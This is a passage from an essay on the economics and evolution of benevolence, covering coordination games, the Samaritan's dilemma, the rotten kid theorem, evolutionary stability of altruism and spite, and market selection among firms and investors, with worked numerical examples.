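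Team reasoning also needs a single best combination. Tilley describes a game in which two players get $9 each if they both choose C or both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players always choose C, since it pays $9 instead of nothing if the other player chooses C, and $10 instead of $9 if the other player chooses D. They therefore get $9 each. Players who give each other's money the same weight as their own see two equally good combinations and may guess differently. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* also finds that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish people don't have.

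### Regan's problem for utilitarians

The philosopher Donald Regan studied a version of Hi-Lo in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Utilitarians usually hold that each person should do whatever will have the best consequences. If two utilitarians both choose low in Hi-Lo, each has obeyed this principle, because each did the best thing available given what the other did, but the result is half as good as it could have been.

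The problem is worse in an example from Parfit. Two people each choose one of three acts, and both want only the best outcome. Parfit ranks the outcomes, and the numbers here are one set that fits his ranking.

| | Other does 1 | Other does 2 | Other does 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Do 2** | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Do 3** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If both do 1, neither could improve the outcome by acting differently, so both have followed the principle successfully. If both do 2, each could have raised the outcome from 3 to 4 by doing 3 instead, so both have failed, even though the outcome is better than if both had done 1.

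Parfit doesn't think that this makes the principle self-defeating, because two people who reach one of the best outcomes have also followed it. He objects that the principle is indeterminate, since both results are consistent with it and it doesn't guide people towards the better one. Regan proposed that people should first find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do their part in whatever plan is best for the cooperators, given how everyone else will behave. Bacharach later gave members of a team very similar advice.

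### When people can count on help

Others can also take advantage of a benevolent person who acts last, because they can predict what she will do. The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma in a 1975 essay. As ProMarket describes it, people who receive help may become less self-reliant and need more and more of it. Buchanan also worried about lasting harm to the helper, who may lack the courage to refuse.

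Suppose Leo has $40 this year and no income next year. Whatever he saves will grow by half. His aunt Martha will have $100 next year, and she wants them both to have plenty to live on then. She ranks outcomes by multiplying the amounts they each have for that year, so she thinks it best to divide any sum equally. Leo wants only to have as much money as possible over the two years.

| | Leo, both years | Martha |
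|---|---|---|
| Martha gives nothing, Leo saves | $60 | $100 |
| Martha shares, Leo saves | $80 | $80 |
| Martha shares, Leo spends his $40 at once | $90 | $50 |

If Leo's aunt Martha were selfish, he would save, because he would get $60 by saving and only $40 by spending. That result would be efficient. Since Martha will share, he spends. Saving would earn him $20 in interest but reduce her gift from $50 to $20, so he would lose $10 overall. His spending is inefficient, because both would have had more if he had saved and she had given him $35. He would then have had $95 and she would have had $65.

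Martha could threaten to give Leo nothing if he doesn't save. He won't believe her, because she will prefer to share once he is penniless. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, note that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish people who break them.

An altruist who expects this may protect herself in a wasteful way. Suppose Martha can pay a $10 fee to lock her money into a pension that only she can draw on. Leo will then save, and next year he will have $60 and she will have $90. She ranks this well above having $50 each, since 90 × 60 is 5,400 and 50 × 50 is 2,500. But a selfish aunt would have had $100 and Leo the same $60, so Martha's benevolence has cost her $10 without benefiting him. Bernheim and Stark describe altruists who do undesirable things to discourage later exploitation, and argue that such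 behaviour can leave everyone in a family worse off.

Altruism may not be the cause of all this. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* points out that Buchanan assumed nothing about why the Samaritan helps. When the paper adds altruism to his model, the dilemma arises only if the Samaritan also dislikes helping someone who does nothing in return. Leo's case partly supports this. If Martha cared only about him, she would give him the whole $100 whether or not he saved. He would then save, because he would keep all the interest, and end up with $160. This is efficient, though Martha would have nothing. Leo wastes money only because he expects a smaller gift if he saves more.

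### Becker's rotten kid

The economist Gary Becker thought that benevolence could make even selfish relatives behave efficiently. *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 1989) states his theorem that if a benevolent head of a household gives money to every member, selfish members have an interest in maximising the family's total income. The head doesn't have to announce rewards or punishments in advance.

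Leo becomes an example if Martha instead wants to equalise all the money that the two of them have over both years, including anything Leo has already spent. If he spends his $40, the total is $140 and each gets $70. If he saves it, the total is $160 and each gets $80, so he saves.

He will also stop harming her. Suppose that next year Leo can make $10 by doing something that costs Martha $30. If his aunt were selfish, he would do it, and each of them would end up with $70. With Martha, doing it would reduce their total by $20 and his half by $10, so he leaves her alone, and each of them has $80. Leo is selfish in both cases, but Martha's benevolence leaves each of them $10 richer.

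The theorem fails if the benevolent person doesn't, or can't, treat everything that matters to the others as part of one sum. Bergstrom shows that the theorem requires transferable utility, meaning roughly that money moves wellbeing from one person to another at a fixed rate, whatever they have done. If free time makes money more enjoyable, for example, a child may be able to attract larger gifts by working too little. Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, extended Becker's model from one period to two and found that the parents' altruism could then cause the inefficiency that Buchanan described. A child who spends everything early is poor later, when a gift will do him the most good, so a loving parent gives him more then.

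Whether Martha should act before or after Leo depends on what he can do. According to *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra 2002), an altruist who moves first can get her favourite outcome only if, at the margin, the selfish person's choice affects only his own payoff. Saving meets this condition. If Martha commits herself this year to giving Leo exactly $20 next year, he will save, and they will have $80 each. An altruist who moves last can get her favourite outcome only if the selfish person can't manipulate the price of his payoff, meaning how much it costs her to make him better off. Dijkstra finds that when an altruist can't get her favourite outcome, the result is also Pareto inefficient.

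If Leo can both spend his savings and make $10 at Martha's expense, and she again looks only at the year ahead, neither order of moves leaves them with the $80 each that she wants. If she waits, he won't harm her, but he won't save either, so he ends up with $90 and she with $50. If she commits to giving him $20, he will save, but he will also take the $10, with the same result. She would do better by her own ranking to commit to giving him nothing, which would leave them with $70 each.

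## Benevolence and adaptiveness under natural selection

Martha often ends up with less money than a selfish aunt would. If richer people had more children who took after them, or more admirers who copied them, each generation would contain fewer people like Martha. The second disadvantage Castelfranchi conceded is that a benevolent agent might be less adaptive in this way.

A benevolent agent gives up some of the payoff that a selfish agent would pursue. But people treat one another according to what they expect in return, so someone known to be benevolent may get more help than someone known to be selfish. Whether the extra help makes up for what the benevolent agent gives away depends on the game and on whether others can tell what she wants.

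### Choosing by preference, spreading by payoff

Economists study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Individuals choose according to preferences that need not match their material payoffs, but their choices determine those payoffs, and the preferences of those who earn more become more common (Ao and Wu, 2026, *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*). The survey *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) treats preferences as the proximate mechanism behind behaviour and evolution as the ultimate driver.

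The approach suits Castelfranchi's claim because every agent in these models is subjectively rational. If the benevolent ones die out, bad reasoning can't be the cause. The models also don't depend on genes, because children can copy their parents' values, students can copy their teachers', and computer users can switch to whichever program earns the most.

Altruism in this sense is a motive, whereas biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises someone else's. William Hamilton's 1964 rule concerns biological altruism. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) states the rule as follows: altruism will evolve if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the donor, and r is how closely they are related. A bee that dies stinging an intruder may fit the rule without wanting anything for the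 hive. Conversely, a woman who wants her partner to do well may be treated so well in return that she leaves more descendants than a selfish rival. She still wants her partner's good for its own sake, whatever caused the desire.

### A game in which some benevolence pays

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, which a journal published in 1998, asked whether evolution favours altruistic or selfish attitudes when people interact rationally. In their game, two players each choose how much effort to make. If one chooses x and the other chooses y, the first gets a material payoff of

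x(ky + m − x)

and the second gets y(kx + m − y). We can think of two farmers who clear ditches on neighbouring land. The number m is what a farmer's first bit of effort would bring him if his neighbour did nothing, and further effort brings less and less. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, is how much the neighbour's effort adds to the return on his own.

Suppose the first farmer adds *a* times his neighbour's payoff to his own. A little more effort changes his own payoff at the rate ky + m − 2x and his neighbour's at the rate ky. He stops when the first rate plus *a* times the second is zero, so he chooses

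x = (m + k(1 + a)y)/2.

When k is positive, a farmer works harder the more his neighbour works and the more he cares about his neighbour. If both farmers have the same weight *a*, both choose x = m/(2 − k(1 + a)).

To find out which weight survives, suppose one farmer becomes slightly more benevolent and therefore works slightly harder. He was already working more than was best for himself, so each extra unit of effort costs him aky. But his neighbour knows what he wants, expects the extra effort, and responds with k(1 + b)/2 units of his own, where b is the neighbour's weight. Each of those units is worth kx to the first farmer. His payoff is highest when the cost equals the gain:

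aky = kx × k(1 + b)/2.

In a population where everyone has the same weight, x = y and b = a, so this becomes a = k(1 + a)/2, or

a = k/(2 − k).

The stable weight thus equals the amount by which a neighbour raises his effort for each extra unit of effort one makes. When k = 1/2, it is 1/3. The table shows a farmer's material payoff when m = 1 and k = 1/2.

| Own weight | Neighbour's weight 0 | Neighbour's weight 1/3 | Neighbour's weight 1 |
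|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.510 |
| 1/3 | 0.446 | 0.469 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

Two selfish farmers get 0.444 each, and two with the stable weight get 0.469 each. Two who care equally about themselves and each other get 0.5 each, the most an equal pair can get. But selection wouldn't sustain that much benevolence, even though it is best for everyone, because in a population of such farmers a selfish newcomer would get 0.510 and a newcomer with a weight of 1/3 would get 0.520.

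Now suppose a selfish newcomer arrives in a population whose members all have a weight of 1/3. He earns 0.465, more than the 0.446 earned by each neighbour he deals with. Selfishness still doesn't spread, because he earns less than the average for the rest of the population. As long as selfish people are rare, the others nearly always deal with one another, so their average is close to 0.469. The newcomer lowers his effort from 0.75 to 0.68, which would raise his earnings if his neighbour kept working as before, but the neighbour sees that he is selfish and cuts back too.

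By the definitions used here, the newcomer is more competitive than his neighbour but less adaptive than the population. In a population of only two, beating the neighbour would be enough for him to spread, and a similar effect can make spite profitable among a few firms. In a large population, farmers with a weight of 1/3 earn the most of the three types against every kind of neighbour in the table, so they would also spread from small numbers among selfish farmers. But their advantage is small, since the selfish newcomer earns less than one per cent below the average, and a modest loss of earnings from being benevolent would cancel it.

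### When benevolence becomes spite

If k is negative, each player's effort harms the other, as when two people fish in the same lake. The formula then gives a negative weight, so the stable motive is wanting the other to do badly. Bester and Güth compared only altruism and self-interest, and found that the outcome depends on whether the players' efforts are strategic complements or substitutes. Efforts are complements if each player wants to do more when the other does more, and substitutes if each wants to do less. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* credits Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov with extending the model to spite in 2000.

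With k = −1/2 and m = 1, the stable weight is −1/5. A spiteful man fishes harder than a selfish one because he likes to see his neighbour catch less. The neighbour knows this and fishes less, which leaves more fish for the spiteful man. A single spiteful man among selfish people therefore earns 0.161, compared with 0.160 for the others, and spite spreads. Once everyone is spiteful, they all earn 0.156, and a selfish newcomer would earn slightly less. So a motive can be adaptive even when it leaves everyone poorer than if they were all selfish.

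An agent with one fixed attitude towards others will also be badly adapted to some of its dealings with them. The stable weight is about 0.05 when k is 0.1, and about 0.82 when k is 0.9. Someone who clears ditches and fishes with the same neighbour would need to be kind to him in the first activity and spiteful in the second.

### Benevolence that looks like reciprocity

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) applies the approach to the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent weights its partner's payoff by δ and its own by 1 − δ. Agents know each other's weights and play an equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs. They then reproduce according to their material payoffs, and offspring inherit their parent's δ unless a mutation replaces it with a random one.

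In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent wants to cooperate with a defector if δ is above 0.2, and with a cooperator if δ is above 0.4. These are the earlier thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 on a different scale, since an agent with δ = 0.4 cares two thirds as much about its partner as about itself. An agent with δ between 0.2 and 0.4 cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, a strategy that tends to lose. According to Salahshour and Couzin, selfish agents take over this game even though every agent can identify them.

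The result changes when the reward for mutual cooperation is more than 4. If it is 4.5, for example, an agent wants to cooperate with a cooperator when δ is above 0.1, but still wants to cooperate with a defector only when δ is above 0.2. An agent with a δ of 0.15 will therefore cooperate with agents that always cooperate and defect against selfish ones. It does this because it cares a little about its partner, enough to give up 0.5 of its own payoff by cooperating but not 1. It has no wish to punish anyone and no concern for fairness. Salahshour and Couzin call this rational reciprocity.

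The table shows what three types earn from each other in this version of the game.

| | Meets a cooperator | Meets a conditional cooperator | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| **Cooperates conditionally (δ = 0.15)** | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 |

When two conditional cooperators meet, both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria. By assumption, they use a third equilibrium, in which each chooses at random and, with these numbers, cooperates half the time. Unconditional cooperators avoid these failures to cooperate, so they spread among conditional ones. Defectors then spread by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. Once few unconditional cooperators are left, conditional cooperators return, because they do as well as defectors against defectors and much better among themselves.

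In simulations with 10,000 agents that all started out selfish, the three types kept replacing one another in this way. Salahshour and Couzin report similar results when agents settle on one of the other equilibria. They also studied two games that are easier for cooperators. In the stag hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator pays more than defecting, unconditional cooperators took over. In the snowdrift game, where even a selfish player would cooperate with a defector, the population settled at the lowest weight that makes an agent always cooperate.

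The abstract claims that such agents solve "all the known strategic problems of two-person, two-strategy games". This is too strong, because they all end up defecting in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma above. The threshold at 4 resembles the one in Bester and Güth's model. Above 4, a player loses less by cooperating when the other player also cooperates, so their cooperation is complementary. Below 4, she loses more in that case, and a benevolent player gives her partner a reason to defect.

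### Hidden motives

All these results assume that players can see what others want. The farmer with a weight of 1/3 did well because his neighbour knew about his benevolence and worked harder in response. Suppose instead that nobody can see anyone's weight, so people act on what is typical in the population. A selfish newcomer then meets a neighbour who expects an ordinary partner and puts in the usual effort of 0.75. The newcomer's best effort is 0.69, and he earns 0.473, more than the 0.469 that the others earn, so his type spreads. As it does, people learn to expect less effort from each other and work less themselves, and the process can continue until everyone is selfish and earns 0.444.

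A benevolent newcomer among selfish farmers has the opposite problem. With a weight of 1/3, she works harder than they do, but they don't know that and make no extra effort for her, so she earns 0.441 while they earn 0.444.

Economists have proved versions of this result for many other games. Alger and Weibull (2012) summarise two of them in *Homo Moralis*. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001) studied finite populations in which more than two people may interact, and Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied pairs who may choose at random among a finite number of options. In both models, people meet at random without knowing each other's preferences, and evolution leads to selfish behaviour. Ely and Yilankaya (2001) had similarly found that stable preferences must produce an equilibrium of the game in material payoffs.

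This supports the premise that Binmore needed when he warned against relying on saints. But the results concern behaviour, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour. In our prisoner's dilemma, someone who cares a tenth as much about her partner as about herself will defect, just like a selfish person. She earns the same payoff, so selection can't remove her motive as long as she plays only this game. Dekel and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't imply that everyone ends up selfish. Ao and Wu state the general conclusion of this literature more carefully when they say that selfishness is "weakly favored".

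Real people's motives are partly visible to others. The economist Robert Frank suggested in 1987 that having a conscience can be advantageous because others can partly recognise trustworthy people. But a selfish person who learned to give the same impression would gain the same trust without the sacrifices of being trustworthy. According to Ao and Wu, Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson (2011) argued that any successful signal will attract mimics until people can no longer learn anything from it, perhaps leading to an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics. Ed Hopkins (2014) proposed a partial remedy, in which altruistic behaviour is itself a costly signal and brings better partners.

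Programs could be easier to read than people. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs which can inspect each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once, if each cooperates only with programs that will do the same. Most software agents that deal with one another are less open. Ao and Wu mention a protocol in which an agent publishes a card listing its identity, provider and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave. The experiments on fine-tuned models also suggest that a designer may be wrong about her own agent's motives, in which case she couldn't truthfully certify them.

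### When like meets like

Benevolence can also survive without being visible if people tend to meet others who share their motives. If benevolent people were rare and met partners at random, they would almost never meet each other. But if they inherit their motives from their parents and usually deal with their siblings, they will often meet people who inherited the same motives.

Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which is the chance that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. For full siblings who each inherit their motives from one parent or the other with equal probability, it is 1/2, because a child with a rare motive almost always has just one parent with that motive, and a sibling has an even chance of inheriting from the same parent. For half-siblings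 it is 1/4. Unrelated people can also sort themselves. If schools teach different ways of doing business, and 30 per cent of graduates go into partnership with schoolmates, σ is 0.3 for business partnerships.

Now suppose that everyone in a population uses strategy x, and a rare newcomer uses y. The newcomer meets its own kind with probability σ and the others with probability 1 − σ, so on average it earns

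(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y),

where π(y, x) is the payoff of someone who uses y against x. This has the same form as the utility of *homo moralis*, the agent that Lu and colleagues tried to create by fine-tuning GPT-4o, with σ in place of κ.

If κ equals σ, a population of *homo moralis* already uses the strategy that would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer can at best match it. Alger and Weibull prove that, under some technical conditions, *homo moralis* with κ = σ is stable against any type that would behave differently, and types that do behave differently can be invaded.

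In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players cooperate. Then

π(x, y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy and π(x, x) = 1 + 3x − x².

If we put these into the utility function, (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x), find the best x for a given y, and then set y = x because both players are of the same type, we get

x = (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ).

*Homo moralis* therefore always defects if κ is 1/4 or less, and always cooperates if κ is 2/3 or more. Between siblings, where κ should be 1/2, it cooperates two thirds of the time, and each sibling earns 2.56 on average. The table shows how newcomers would do in such a population.

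| Newcomer | Earns from its own kind | Earns from the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| Cooperates two thirds of the time | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The defector exploits cooperators, but half the time it meets a sibling that also defects, and they get 1 each. Cooperators can easily invade a population of defecting siblings. The defectors get 1 each, while a rare cooperator averages 1.5, because it gets 3 when it meets its own kind and nothing when it meets a defector.

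Alger and Weibull claim more than their theorem proves when they conclude that natural selection eliminates selfish agents wherever σ is positive and people's choices affect one another's payoffs. For half-siblings in this game, *homo moralis* and a selfish agent both defect, so selection can't favor one over the other. They have better grounds for predicting that the same person will be moral with her family and selfish in an anonymous market, because σ is high in the family and close to zero in the market.

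They also insist that *homo moralis* is not irrational, because its preferences can be represented by a utility function. It ranks strategies completely and transitively, as Castelfranchi's amended claim requires. However, it breaks one of the further conditions that economists usually impose on choices between gambles. If κ is positive, the value it gives to cooperating half the time is generally not halfway between the values it gives to cooperating and defecting. Anyone who counts those conditions as part of rationality will have to call the motive that this model favours irrational.

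### Moralists and altruists

Because *homo moralis* ignores its partner's payoff, it can be less helpful than a selfish person. The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested this example to Alger and Weibull. Two people each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get 0.5 each, and if both choose B, they get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose a visitor comes to a country where everyone always chooses A.

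A selfish visitor will choose B, to get 1 instead of 0.5, and the local person he meets will get 2. An altruist who cares equally about both of them will do the same. A *homo moralis* with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if both people did it. She will choose A three fifths of the time, which gives the local person 1.1 on average.

Alger and Weibull apply the model to a dictator game in which chance decides who is rich. *Homo moralis* gives because, before it knew its role, it would have wanted rich people to share with poor ones. In one example, one person has 11 units of money and the other has 1, and *homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 gives away 3. This giving is a kind of insurance. Many people do give in dictator games, as the model predicts, but this is weak evidence that they think this way, because the predicted gifts depend on the value the examples assume for each extra unit of money.

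Akdeniz and colleagues argue that altruism can still survive, even if evolution favours *homo moralis* when like meets like. They found a loophole in the definition of stability, which requires *homo moralis* to earn more than newcomers in every equilibrium. If there is no equilibrium, *homo moralis* meets this requirement automatically, without any comparison of payoffs. A game can lack an equilibrium because the definition doesn't let players randomise unless the game already includes random strategies.

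There are two ways to let players randomise, depending on whether *homo moralis* imagines its partner copying its whole strategy or each action it might take. Akdeniz and colleagues found that under one version, *homo moralis* can behave quite differently from altruists who give their partner a weight of σ, but wherever it does, altruists can invade. Under the other version, altruists can't invade, but every equilibrium between two *homo moralis* agents is also an equilibrium between two altruists. They found the same pattern when they let players take different roles.

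The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the overlap. In the random equilibrium described earlier, altruists with a weight of 1/2 cooperate two thirds of the time, as do siblings of the *homo moralis* type. Their material payoffs are the same, so selection favors neither motive over the other in this game. Both motives do better than selfishness among siblings, which matters more for Castelfranchi's concession because it means benevolence can be adaptive there even if nobody can see it.

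### A visible promise that selects against those who make it

A tool that makes cooperation visible might seem to substitute for shared ancestry between strangers whose motives are hidden. Ao and Wu examine such a tool, a "moral AI" that acts for its user in a prisoner's dilemma and can only cooperate. It needn't have any motive of its own, and anyone can see who uses it. People may instead choose an unconstrained AI that does whatever they want.

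Some people in the model are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation beyond its payoff. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and mutual cooperation is worth an extra 3 to a conditional cooperator. She will cooperate if she thinks there is at least an even chance that her partner will. If only a third of the population are like her, she defects and so does everyone else, so everyone gets 1 and selection favours neither type.

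When the moral AI becomes available, 60 per cent of the conditional cooperators adopt it. The others cooperate with its users because they can be sure that the users will cooperate in return. Selfish people defect against everyone. On average, users earn 1, conditional cooperators who don't use the AI earn 1.4, and selfish people earn 1.8. The users accept their lower earnings because they get the extra value of mutual cooperation more often.

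Cooperation has increased, and nobody earns less than before, but selfish people now earn the most and become more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls from a third towards a sixth, at which point they no longer benefit from using the moral AI. Everyone then defects, as they did before the moral AI existed, but half of the conditional cooperators have gone. Boitani and Bowles worried that incentives could weaken people's existing concern for others. In this model, that concern becomes rarer because the people who have it leave fewer successors, not because it weakens in anyone.

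The decline depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can see a partner's AI and refuse to play, there is an equilibrium in which everybody uses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use it too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone earns 3, and conditional cooperators no longer decline. Ao and Wu show that there are also equilibria in which selfish people still earn more, so the right to refuse protects conditional cooperators only if enough people use it in the same way.

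## Benevolence and competitiveness among firms and investors

A person who can refuse to deal with selfish partners has some protection against them, but a business can't choose whether to have competitors. If a baker gives away a tenth of her bread and the baker across the street sells all of his, he will have more money for ovens and advertising. Castelfranchi's third concession was that a benevolent agent might be less competitive in this way.

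### The market selection argument

Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximise profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Real managers know much less, and some want things other than profit. Economists have often replied that this doesn't matter, because competition removes firms that don't maximise profit.

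Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared the economy to natural selection. Firms try things without knowing what will work, and the ones that make a profit survive, whether they succeeded through calculation, imitation or luck, and whatever their owners were trying to achieve. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman used selection to defend the usual assumption that firms maximise profit. He thought that profit maximisation summarises the conditions for survival well enough for economists to treat firms as if they aimed at it.

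Alchian's test requires a firm to make a positive profit, while Friedman's requires it to make the largest profit possible. Suppose Rosa's bakery makes £20,000 a year and would make £30,000 if she stopped giving bread away. The bakery passes Alchian's test but fails Friedman's.

The tests give the same result when competition is fierce enough. If new bakeries keep opening until the best-run one barely covers its costs, Rosa loses £10,000 by giving away £10,000 of bread. Someone has to cover that loss. Rosa could accept less for her own work than she would earn elsewhere, or find customers like the one Robbins imagined, who pays extra for his bread because he cares about the baker.

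A profitable firm can also slowly fall behind its competitors. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that firms that maximise profit have the most earnings to reinvest, so they grow fastest and come to dominate the market. If Rosa and a rival own equal bakeries that each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital, and she gives away a fifth of her profit while he reinvests everything, her capital grows by 8 per cent a year and his by 10. After forty years, her bakery has never made a loss and is almost 22 times its original size, but it is less competitive than his and 48 per cent of its size.

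In all of these examples, Rosa falls behind because of what she does with the bakery's money. If she ran the bakery exactly as her rival runs his, and gave away only what she would otherwise have spent on holidays, her giving would not put her at a competitive disadvantage. The argument therefore applies only to unselfish conduct that costs the firm money, and an owner can be unselfish in other ways.

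*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* raises a further difficulty. Profitable firms would grow and unprofitable ones would shrink if prices stayed the same, but prices change as firms grow and shrink. A large enough firm can change them on purpose.

### Giving up profit to beat a rival

In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) showed that Friedman's claim can fail when firms have market power, meaning that each is large enough to affect the price. A firm may then do something that lowers its own profit but lowers its rivals' profits even more, which Schaffer calls spiteful behaviour.

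Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price of 12 minus their total output. If one firm makes 4 units and the other makes q, the other's profit is q(8 − q), which is highest when q is also 4. It is therefore an equilibrium for both firms to make 4. The table compares this equilibrium with some other combinations of output.

| First firm makes | Second firm makes | Price | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
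|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the first firm makes 6 instead of 4, it loses 4 in profit and its rival loses 8, so it ends up 4 ahead. If it makes 2, which maximises the two firms' combined profit, it also loses 4, but its rival gains 8, so it ends up 12 behind. The spiteful firm, which makes 6, therefore earns the same profit as the firm that cares equally about its rival, which makes 2, but only the spiteful firm beats its rival, so maximising profit and beating a competitor are different aims.

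Being ahead can decide which firm survives. Suppose each firm must also pay a rent of 10. If both produce 4 units, each has 6 left after rent. If the first firm produces 6 while its rival stays at 4, the first has 2 left and the rival loses 2. The rival's most profitable response is to cut its output to 3, but it still loses 1, while the first firm has 8 left. If this continues, the rival, which maximises its profit every period, will run out of money and fail Alchian's test.

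Even an owner who feels no spite and wants only money might accept lower profits for a while, because once the rival has closed, the first firm can go on making 6 and will earn 36 before rent. But the strategy is risky. If both owners want to beat each other, both make 6, the price falls to zero, and neither can pay the rent.

Spite is also effective only when a firm has few rivals. One wheat farmer among thousands can't lower the price enough to hurt anyone. Even a firm that hurts its neighbour may fall behind firms elsewhere, just as the selfish newcomer earned more than the benevolent farmer he dealt with, but his selfishness didn't spread.

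An owner might also make 6 units out of kindness to customers. When total output rises from 8 to 10, the difference between what customers would have paid and what they do pay grows from 32 to 50. If the owner values each unit of this gain at 0.4 units of her own profit, her best output against a rival who makes 4 is 6. She beats him just as the spiteful owner did. So in this market benevolence towards customers makes a firm more competitive, although benevolence towards a competitor makes it less so.

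### Which investors keep their wealth

Investors compete for shares of total wealth, so an investor who gives money away seems bound to lose. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended work they began in 1992 on which investors survive in the long run and which vanish. An investor vanishes if their consumption shrinks towards zero.

In complete markets, people can trade claims on every possible future event, such as a claim that pays £1 if next year's harvest fails. Investors' survival in these markets depends entirely on their discount factors and beliefs. A discount factor measures patience. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 gives next year's wellbeing 95 per cent of the weight she gives this year's.

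Attitude to risk drops out because of how people trade. Each investor buys claims until an extra pound spent on any of them is worth the same to her. The value of a claim that pays in year t depends on her discount factor raised to the power t, on how likely she thinks the event is, and on how much she would value a little more consumption if it happened. Suppose Nora has a discount factor of 0.95, Ivan has one of 0.96, and they agree about all the probabilities. Since they face the same prices,

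(Nora's value of extra consumption) / (Ivan's value of extra consumption) = K × (0.96/0.95)^t,

where K depends on how rich each was at the start. The right-hand side grows without limit. If the economy's total output stays within fixed bounds, Ivan can never have so much that extra consumption becomes worthless to him. Nora must therefore value extra consumption more and more, which happens only if she has less and less. A person's attitude to risk determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as she gets richer, so it affects how fast Nora vanishes but can't save her.

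With logarithmic utility, each person spends a fixed share of wealth every year, 5 per cent for Nora and 4 per cent for Ivan. They have the same beliefs, so they hold the same investments and earn the same return. The ratio of Nora's wealth to Ivan's is therefore multiplied by 0.95/0.96 each year. If they start with equal wealth, Nora has about 35 per cent as much as Ivan after 100 years and about half of one per cent as much after 500. If they disliked risk more, and had a utility of −1/c from consuming c, Nora's consumption would still be 59 per cent of Ivan's after 100 years, but the ratio would keep falling.

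False beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose two equally patient investors with logarithmic utility bet on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One knows this, and the other thinks the coin is fair. Each divides her stake between heads and tails according to her beliefs. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the mistaken investor has (0.5/0.6)^60 × (0.5/0.4)^40 of the other's wealth, or about 13 per cent. But investors can learn, and Blume and Easley show that, other things being equal, the market favours those who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs didn't rule out the truth. Among these, it favours those with fewer unknown quantities to learn about.

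The implication for altruists is an inference from the theorem, not part of it. Suppose Grace is as patient as Ivan, but her utility each year is the logarithm of what she consumes plus a third of the logarithm of what she gives away. Like Ivan, she will spend 4 per cent of her wealth each year, 3 per cent on herself and 1 per cent on gifts, so her wealth will keep up with his forever. Her giving reduces her consumption by a quarter but does not reduce her share of wealth.

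If Grace instead spent 4 per cent of her wealth on herself each year and gave away another 1 per cent, she would keep 95 per cent, as Nora does, and fall behind at the same rate. A generous investor falls behind as fast as an impatient one who spends the same total.

An altruist may also be unusually patient. Suppose Grace cares about people who will live long after her, and this raises her discount factor to 0.97. After 100 years, the fortune held by her or whoever carries on her plan will be about 2.8 times Ivan's. If the plan is to give everything away then, she will no longer be an investor, but she will have done what she wanted. Someone who wants to relieve hunger today has less reason to wait, so two equally benevolent people can have very different prospects as investors.

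Benevolence could also do damage by distorting beliefs. An investor who hopes that kind companies will prosper, and therefore overestimates their profits, will lose money to investors who don't overestimate them. But her losses then come from wishful thinking, and a selfish investor who became too fond of a car company would have the same problem.

In a later paper, Blume and Easley show that the conditions for survival in this earlier work are necessary but not sufficient. They also find that when markets are incomplete, as they are in practice, other features of people's preferences can matter and the selection argument fails. For example, someone who can't insure against losing her job may save more than an equally patient person who worries less about it. An altruist who expects to have to rescue her relatives might save more for a similar reason, and grow richer than a selfish person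 who has only himself to look after.

### Firms that their workers run

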